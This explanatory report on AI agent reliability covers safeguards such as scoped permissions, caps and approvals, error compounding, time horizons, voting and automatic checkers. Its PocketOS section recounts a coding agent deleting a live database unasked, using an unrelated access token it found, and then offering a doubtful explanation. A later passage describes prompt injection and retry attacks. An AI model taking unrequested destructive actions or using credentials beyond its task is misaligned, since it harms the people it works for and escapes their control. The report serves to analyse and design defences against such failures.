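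Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle for developers, who address it more through system design than through better models. In the survey, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge, but only 29 people answered, and the category also included speed and the ability to serve more users. The study covers agents that reached at least a pilot and has no comparison group of abandoned projects, so it can't show that fixed workflows and short runs made these agents succeed.

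The sample has other limits. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. They advertised the survey largely through events and courses connected with Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some teams couldn't take part because of company policies. The researchers therefore present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

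Surveys from 2026 suggest that agents are allowed to do more than before, but that people still approve much of what they do. The software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026, mostly from people who already work closely with AI. Among those using agents, 90% let them change data, up from 52% a year earlier. This included 65% who allowed changes with a person involved and 25% who gave agents full autonomy, while the other 10% kept them read-only. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Of these, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

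Usage records show a similar pattern without relying on self-reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million agent actions taken through the company's API. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, often without seeing what the customer's other software did, and almost half of them were in software engineering.

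### Limiting the damage

A refund agent needs to read orders and send money back to the card used for the purchase, but not to change a customer's bank details, issue gift cards or delete accounts. If its permissions are limited to what it needs, the payment service rejects those other actions even when the model requests them. An instruction in the prompt is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows it.

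Read-only access is stricter still. The agent could investigate a request and recommend a refund, but an employee would have to issue it. Six of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed used this approach. One team's agent diagnoses faults in online services and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out. Read-only access prevents the agent from doing direct damage, but it also means the agent can't complete the task unattended.

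Three teams tested their agents' changes in a sandbox first, and another put a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the real system. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. This was difficult because the agent could sometimes get around the restrictions when its tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

A spending cap limits the total loss even when the error rate is unknown. The $200 limit on each refund isn't enough on its own, because a fault that approved 1,000 false claims could still cost $200,000. If the shop also caps refunds at $5,000 a day, it can't lose more than that before someone has a chance to investigate. The disadvantage is that after a product recall, when hundreds of customers are owed money, most have to wait.

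Reversible actions give people time to correct mistakes. If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours before the money leaves, staff can cancel a wrong one. But the delay helps only if someone notices the error in time, and it makes honest customers wait a day longer. Delayed deletion and backups offer similar protection for data. A backup has to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't work, or the same mistake can destroy both copies.

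The software can wait for a person's approval before taking an action that can't be reversed, such as sending an email to a customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching approval requirements to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing them as an agent shows it is reliable.

Where the approval happens also matters. Many companies handle approvals in a separate system, and *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that the software running the workflow then can't ensure that every route to the action passes through an approval. The paper proposes recording the decision within the workflow and checking it immediately before the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested approval points in simulated retail tasks, running 100 cases twice for each of three models, once with the action approved and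 once with it rejected. None of the 300 rejected actions took effect, which puts the upper bound on the rate at which rejected actions take effect at 3.7% for each model. Seven of the 300 approved actions were never completed.

Even an approval step that works technically depends on the person using it. In August 2026, Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones, and about a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some may have liked the agent's suggestions, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. People may also have been less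 careful than they would be with their own files, because nothing real was at stake.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but these participants approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them more trusting, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

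Frequent requests for approval also wear people down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a review of 59 papers and 21 commercial systems, which concluded that current designs leave users with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled agents. In Anthropic's data, new users of its coding agent turned off manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so many of them were probably still watching. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and they made up 0.8% of all actions as in Anthropic's sample, a person would get about one request per 125 actions.

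### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described the events the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing, and found that some login credentials didn't match.
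2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway's programming interface, which carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
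5. The volume contained the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

By Saturday, customers were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

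A token that permitted only domain changes would have stopped the deletion at the fourth step. Railway's developer relations engineer, Abdelwahab, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token instead had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab says that tokens restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment were available, but that Railway's website didn't make the choice clear. A token restricted to staging should have protected the live database. But PocketOS may have needed to manage domains on its live system, and a token for that project might still have allowed the agent to delete the volume. Limiting the token to certain actions would have been safer than limiting it to one part of the account.

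Requiring a person to confirm the deletion would also have prevented it, provided the agent couldn't give the confirmation itself. An agent can type "DELETE", so Crane suggests sending the request by text message or email. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion too, but it couldn't have changed domains.

With an undo period, the deletion would have caused only a brief interruption. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its programming interface. The company has since closed this gap, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Railway eventually recovered the data from disaster backups it stored elsewhere, but PocketOS hadn't known it could count on them, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

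The written safeguard failed. When asked to explain itself, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover a storage volume. The agent also said it had "guessed", but that is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. Crane's main conclusion, which doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, is that instructions to a model are only advice and the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

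### When someone wants the system to fail

PocketOS suffered an ordinary fault, as nobody was trying to delete its data. An error rate measured on ordinary cases says little about what happens when someone is trying to cause an error. The measured rate is an average over the inputs that normally arrive:

e = Σ P(x)·r(x),

where P(x) is the share of cases with input x and r(x) is the chance that the system gets that input wrong. Suppose the refund agent approves a false claim whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase, and one honest customer in 100,000 happens to use it. The phrase adds 0.001% to the error rate, and a test of 3,000 ordinary requests has a 97% chance of missing it. Someone who discovers the phrase can use it in every message, and the agent will then be wrong every time. The agent hasn't changed, but P(x) has.

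Attackers can also retry. If a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one refund. The attacker needs only one success (as in pass@k), so the shop needs the agent to refuse every time (as in pass^k). An attacker will also aim for the largest refund available, which raises the loss per error.

Someone other than the user can attack an agent by hiding instructions in material that it reads, such as a web page, a document or the description of a tool. This is called prompt injection. Yan built a program that uses a language model to classify tools by what they can do, so that a user's rules can block the dangerous ones. With ordinary tool descriptions, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Yan didn't test it on descriptions written to deceive it, and warns that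 it isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

Limits outside the model are more reliable because they don't depend on why the model made a mistake. A daily cap of $5,000 limits losses equally whether the cause is fraud or a software fault. But an attacker can adapt to these limits too, for example by using up the cap every day with 25 claims of $200. The shop would also need limits for each customer and card, and someone to investigate when the cap is reached.

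## How errors build up over long tasks and how splitting and voting reduce them

A refund takes an agent only a few steps, but moving a company's records to a new database may take hundreds, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and any error is fatal, the chance of completing the task is p^n. Even small error rates then add up quickly:

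| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

To get 100 steps right 99% of the time, an agent can afford only about one error in 10,000 steps.

The formula does not hold if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A refund agent that enters a wrong order number may get an error message and look the number up again. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of success rises to (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n. For 100 steps that each have a 99% chance of success, repairing half of the errors raises the overall chance of success from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine tenths raises it to 90%.

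In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested how well the simple formula describes real models. Nine models worked through four kinds of artificial task of increasing length, such as following a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of the form p^n fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. GPT-4o-mini correctly followed every chain of two or four links, but only 20% of those with eight links and 7% of those with 16. Agents rarely recovered after a first error, partly because in several tasks a wrong intermediate result makes every later one wrong too.

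But the risk of error per step rose during long runs instead of staying constant. Step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The models were also small or old by the standards of 2026, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the rates. Mittal's forecasts for real workloads are doubtful, because the average step reliability of 0.61 would give 2% success over eight steps, not the 42% the paper projects.

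### Time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into countable steps, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not to how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

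METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of success across tasks of that length. But its chances on individual tasks varied widely. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

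METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is then h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A simpler curve fits the same data about as well, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has made no fatal error so far always has the same chance of making one in the next minute of human working time. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

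success rate = 0.5^(t/h).

If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is then about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the length for 99% success is about a seventieth. Ord took this model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

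Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to let the hazard rate change during a task:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. A falling hazard implies more success than a constant one on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones.

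The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal at the success rates that unattended operation requires. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, using illustrative values for β and k:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
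| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 1 second |

The gap can be wider with the values fitted to METR's data. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The data don't show which curve is right, since each fitted seven of Hamilton's 14 models better. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, but expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% ones.

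Even the 50% horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A company that needs 99% success on ten-minute tasks would therefore learn more from testing a model on 300 of its own such tasks than from any published horizon.

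### Whether the risk changes during a task

The measured risk of failure per hour can fall as tasks get longer even if agents don't become more dependable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and each task has a constant risk of failure per hour. An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is one hour for the hard tasks and 16 hours for the easy ones. Across both kinds, its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% at two hours, 50% at three and 45% at four. The apparent risk of failure falls from 27% in the first hour to 10% in the fourth because the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy kind.

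Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any of METR's curves with a slope of 1 or less could arise from such a mixture. If the slope is below 1, the same curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running every task several times helps separate these explanations, but only if the beginning of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own.

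Zhao tested that condition with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Each 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such pairs, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. In later experiments with new tasks, the gap was 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, had a gap of 31.5 points on the first 48 steps of 96-step tasks.

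The main cause was the longer input. Zhao gave the models the 48-entry lists but asked only for the first 24 results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for nearly all of the loss, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and most of the rest appeared when the model also had to produce more results. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

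The experiments covered two small models and one kind of arithmetic, without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent in an office. But they suggest dividing a long task into short ones and confirming each result before starting the next. A short input, however, helps only if it contains everything the next step requires. When Mittal shortened the agent's history and passed on a summary of the current state, success fell faster as tasks grew longer.

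### A million steps without an error

MAKER, a system from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, makes a separate model call for each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

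The system handles each move as follows:

1. The software gives the model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The software discards any response that is too long (over 750 tokens in the main run) or has the wrong format, because both are signs that the model has become confused.
3. It repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

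The effect of the voting is easy to calculate if there is only one wrong answer to compete with. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and which is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. Every winning sequence pairs up with a losing one in this way, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as to lose. The chance of a right decision is therefore

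p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, this gives the following results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success, a task a thousand times as long would need k = 6 instead of 4.

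Voting on longer stretches would take far more computation. If the model wrote out 1,000 moves at a time, each with a 99% chance of being right, only about one attempt in 23,000 would contain no error, and the software would need several error-free attempts before the right answer could win the vote.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning that made an error on about one in 1,000 steps. They calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success, which by their formula holds for any error rate up to about 0.36%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. This took over three million model calls, with at least three per step. The team estimates that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models it considered. Nearly all of the cost came from the first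 three votes on each step, because few steps needed more. This was a single run, so it shows that such a result is possible but not how often the system would achieve it.

### What the result depends on

The prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, so the system only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could do the same, and present the puzzle as a test of execution. In office work, finding the steps is often part of the job. An agent investigating why two accounts don't balance has to see the result of each step before it can choose the next. In a smaller experiment, the team let the model divide up multiplication problems itself. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, though multiplication also has a standard method and a single correct answer.

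Voting also requires answers that software can compare. MAKER counts two answers as equal only if they match exactly. That would work for a refund amount or an item number, but two good emails to the same customer will rarely use the same words. Another model could judge whether two emails mean the same thing, but it would make some errors.

The right answer also has to be the most common one at every step, not just on average. Suppose each vote at one step has a 40% chance of being right, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Voting with k = 3 then lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%, and k = 4 lowers it to 16%. One such step would probably ruin the task, even if all the others were nearly perfect.

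MAKER came close to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of one peg. In the two wrong responses the paper prints, the model made the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the software counted them as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move. If the software had compared only the moves, the decision might have been closer.

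The calculation assumes that errors are independent. The team tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. By the 3/n rule, however, the model could still get up to 0.03% of steps wrong both times, or about 300 in the full puzzle. The full run provided better evidence. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. They were both wrong on considerably more steps when the software accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses removed many of these shared errors, and this reduction mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

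### Errors that voters share

Voting corrects an error only if the model makes it in fewer than half of its attempts. On about three quarters of the business tasks described in the first section, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts, so voting among them would not have changed the outcome.

Correlation between errors makes extra votes less valuable, just as it did for similar invoices in a test. If all the votes on a question are treated as one group, the same formula shows that eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand votes are worth only about ten. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to lower the correlation on competition mathematics by telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. This didn't help, and the choice of model mattered more than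 the voting method.

Shared errors also limit how much voting can help, however many votes are cast. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr, calculates that five votes with a 5% error rate each produce a wrong majority only 0.11% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent. If 1% of cases instead mislead every voter, and the remaining errors are independent and keep each voter's overall error rate at 5%, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time. That is nine times as often, even though the correlation between any two voters' errors is only about 0.19.

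Combining systems that different people built is an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but separate teams can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of this approach in which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. They ran each version on a million test cases. Most of the versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

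Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

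Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the same correct answer both appear wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident errors on difficult science questions, and it lists flawed questions and similar training data as possible explanations.

Tests of actual votes confirm that combining models can achieve very little. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for predictions about share prices. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model, because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. Forecasting is an extreme case, since an unexpected market movement can make every forecaster wrong at once. But in *Do Large Language Models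 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the questions had settled answers, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors, but not necessarily the number of errors they share. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of cases. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.36, that share is 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while lowering the error rate to 7% instead reduces it to 2.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more different one.

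*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. The study used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

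Choosing among models' answers can't help when every model is wrong, and the correlation between pairs of models also doesn't show how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this directly. All 17 models failed on 5.2% of the MATH-500 mathematics problems, so no method of combining them could score above 94.8%. For each of the 130 graduate-level science questions that all 52 models had answered, at least one model was right. For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right. At least one model nearly always gave the correct answer, but the majority often chose another, so the system would have needed some way to recognise the correct answer other than counting votes.

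## Checking outputs by machine

A checker is an automatic test that accepts or rejects an output before it takes effect. When several attempts at a task include a correct one, a checker can pick it out without a majority vote. Checkers are most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once may take hours, but a program can check a finished timetable for clashes in a fraction of a second. Other outputs are nearly as hard to check as to produce. A checker would have to work through an entire 200-page contract to confirm that a summary of it omits nothing important.

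### The error rate after a check

Three numbers determine how many errors remain. They are the system's error rate e, the checker's detection rate d (the share of wrong outputs it rejects) and its false-rejection rate f (the share of right outputs it rejects). Of all outputs, a share e(1 − d) are wrong but accepted, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) are right and accepted. Among the accepted outputs, therefore,

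residual error rate = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

Suppose a refund agent gets 10% of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a checker detects 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right decisions. The checker accepts 10 wrong decisions and 855 right ones, so about 1.2% of the accepted decisions are wrong. The shop has to handle the 135 rejected decisions another way, although 45 of them were right. To bring the error rate among accepted decisions down to 0.1%, the checker would have to detect about 99.1% of the errors.

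A checker's detection rate depends on which errors the agent makes. Developers might plant mistakes in good outputs and find that the checker catches 90% of them. But if half of the agent's real errors are misreadings of the returns policy, and the checker catches only 20% of those and 90% of the rest, it catches 55% of errors overall and 5% of accepted decisions are wrong. This risk is greater when the checker uses the same model as the agent, since it may misread the policy in the same way.

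Improving the system can also make its errors harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites work by Zhou and colleagues on a model that judged answers without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger. If a stronger model cut the error rate from 20% to 10% but detection fell by that much, wrong answers would rise from 7.4% to 8.4% of those accepted, assuming the checker rejected no right answers.

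Developers need to measure how many of the current system's errors the checker catches, but these errors become rarer as the system improves. At an error rate of 1%, someone has to examine about 5,000 outputs to find 50 errors. Even if the checker catches all 50, its miss rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule.

### Proof checkers

The strongest checkers verify formal proofs. In a language such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a program to confirm every logical step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small component called the kernel checks these steps, so nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof.

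On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Nobody had read every line. Volunteers had instead confirmed four things:

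1. **The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.** It is a short definition in Mathlib, Lean's library of standard mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on the work behind it over a year earlier.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 files with no errors.
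3. **The code proves that exact statement.** Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's definition.
4. **Several independent checkers accept the proof.** On large computers, one took 28 minutes and another just over three.

Machines could do nearly all of this except the first step. People still had to judge whether the formal statement matched the intended meaning, but they could do so without following the proof.

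The first step, stating the theorem in Lean, can easily go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because Lean will accept its proof.

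A statement may also rest on long definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof it accompanies is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. An AI model that translates an argument into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step. The formal theorem still holds, but readers can't assume that Lean has checked the written argument.

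The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a separate bug in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report, and the newest version of nanoda already had a fix for its own bug.

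Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical about second checkers. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past the original kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a deliberate search had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Lean now also includes checkers that are mathematically proven to accept only valid proofs. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), this rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but the software that compiles or runs it could still have bugs. Volunteers used two of these checkers on the Riemann proof.

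Success in most office tasks can't be defined in formal logic. Developers could formally prove that a refund program never pays out more than the customer paid, but not that a customer's lamp arrived broken.

### Exact rules and reconciliation with records

An exact rule tests a condition that ordinary code can evaluate. For a refund, the code can confirm that the order exists, that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid and that the shop hasn't already refunded the item. Reconciliation compares an output with an independent record, such as a bank statement. If the records are right, an output that passes these checks meets the conditions, but it can still be wrong. For example, if the agent refunds the wrong one of two $40 shirts, the amounts still match. Two bookkeeping errors can also cancel out in a total.

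Mathematics tests that compare only the final answer can accept solutions with faulty reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of a model's answers to 100 questions. About 8% of the answers with the right final result rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest of five levels, which had only 20 questions, the share was about 30%.

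More often, exact rules reject good outputs because of their form. A rule that compares text will reject "0.5" if the record contains "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by automatic checkers were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common answer checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same correct answers written in different ways. These mistakes cost money because someone has to redo or review good work, but they don't let errors through.

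### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs, break a part of the software that the tests don't cover, or be too messy to maintain.

METR measured how often open-source projects would reject AI-written code that passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 265 AI-written patches (code changes) that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for that approval rate, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches.

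Developers are less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when both pass automatic tests, according to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). This reluctance can't explain METR's result, because the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Many of the rejected patches worked but had problems with style or project standards. Others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. The agents in METR's study had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested dates from 2025.

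Stronger tests give a better idea of how much passing code is faulty. One research team extended the tests for the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the extended tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests.

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by AI agents and software engineers found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken. Some tests rejected working programs because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete programs passed.

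Having a language model write more tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which 62% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak test suites rejected a known correct solution.

### Comparison with sources

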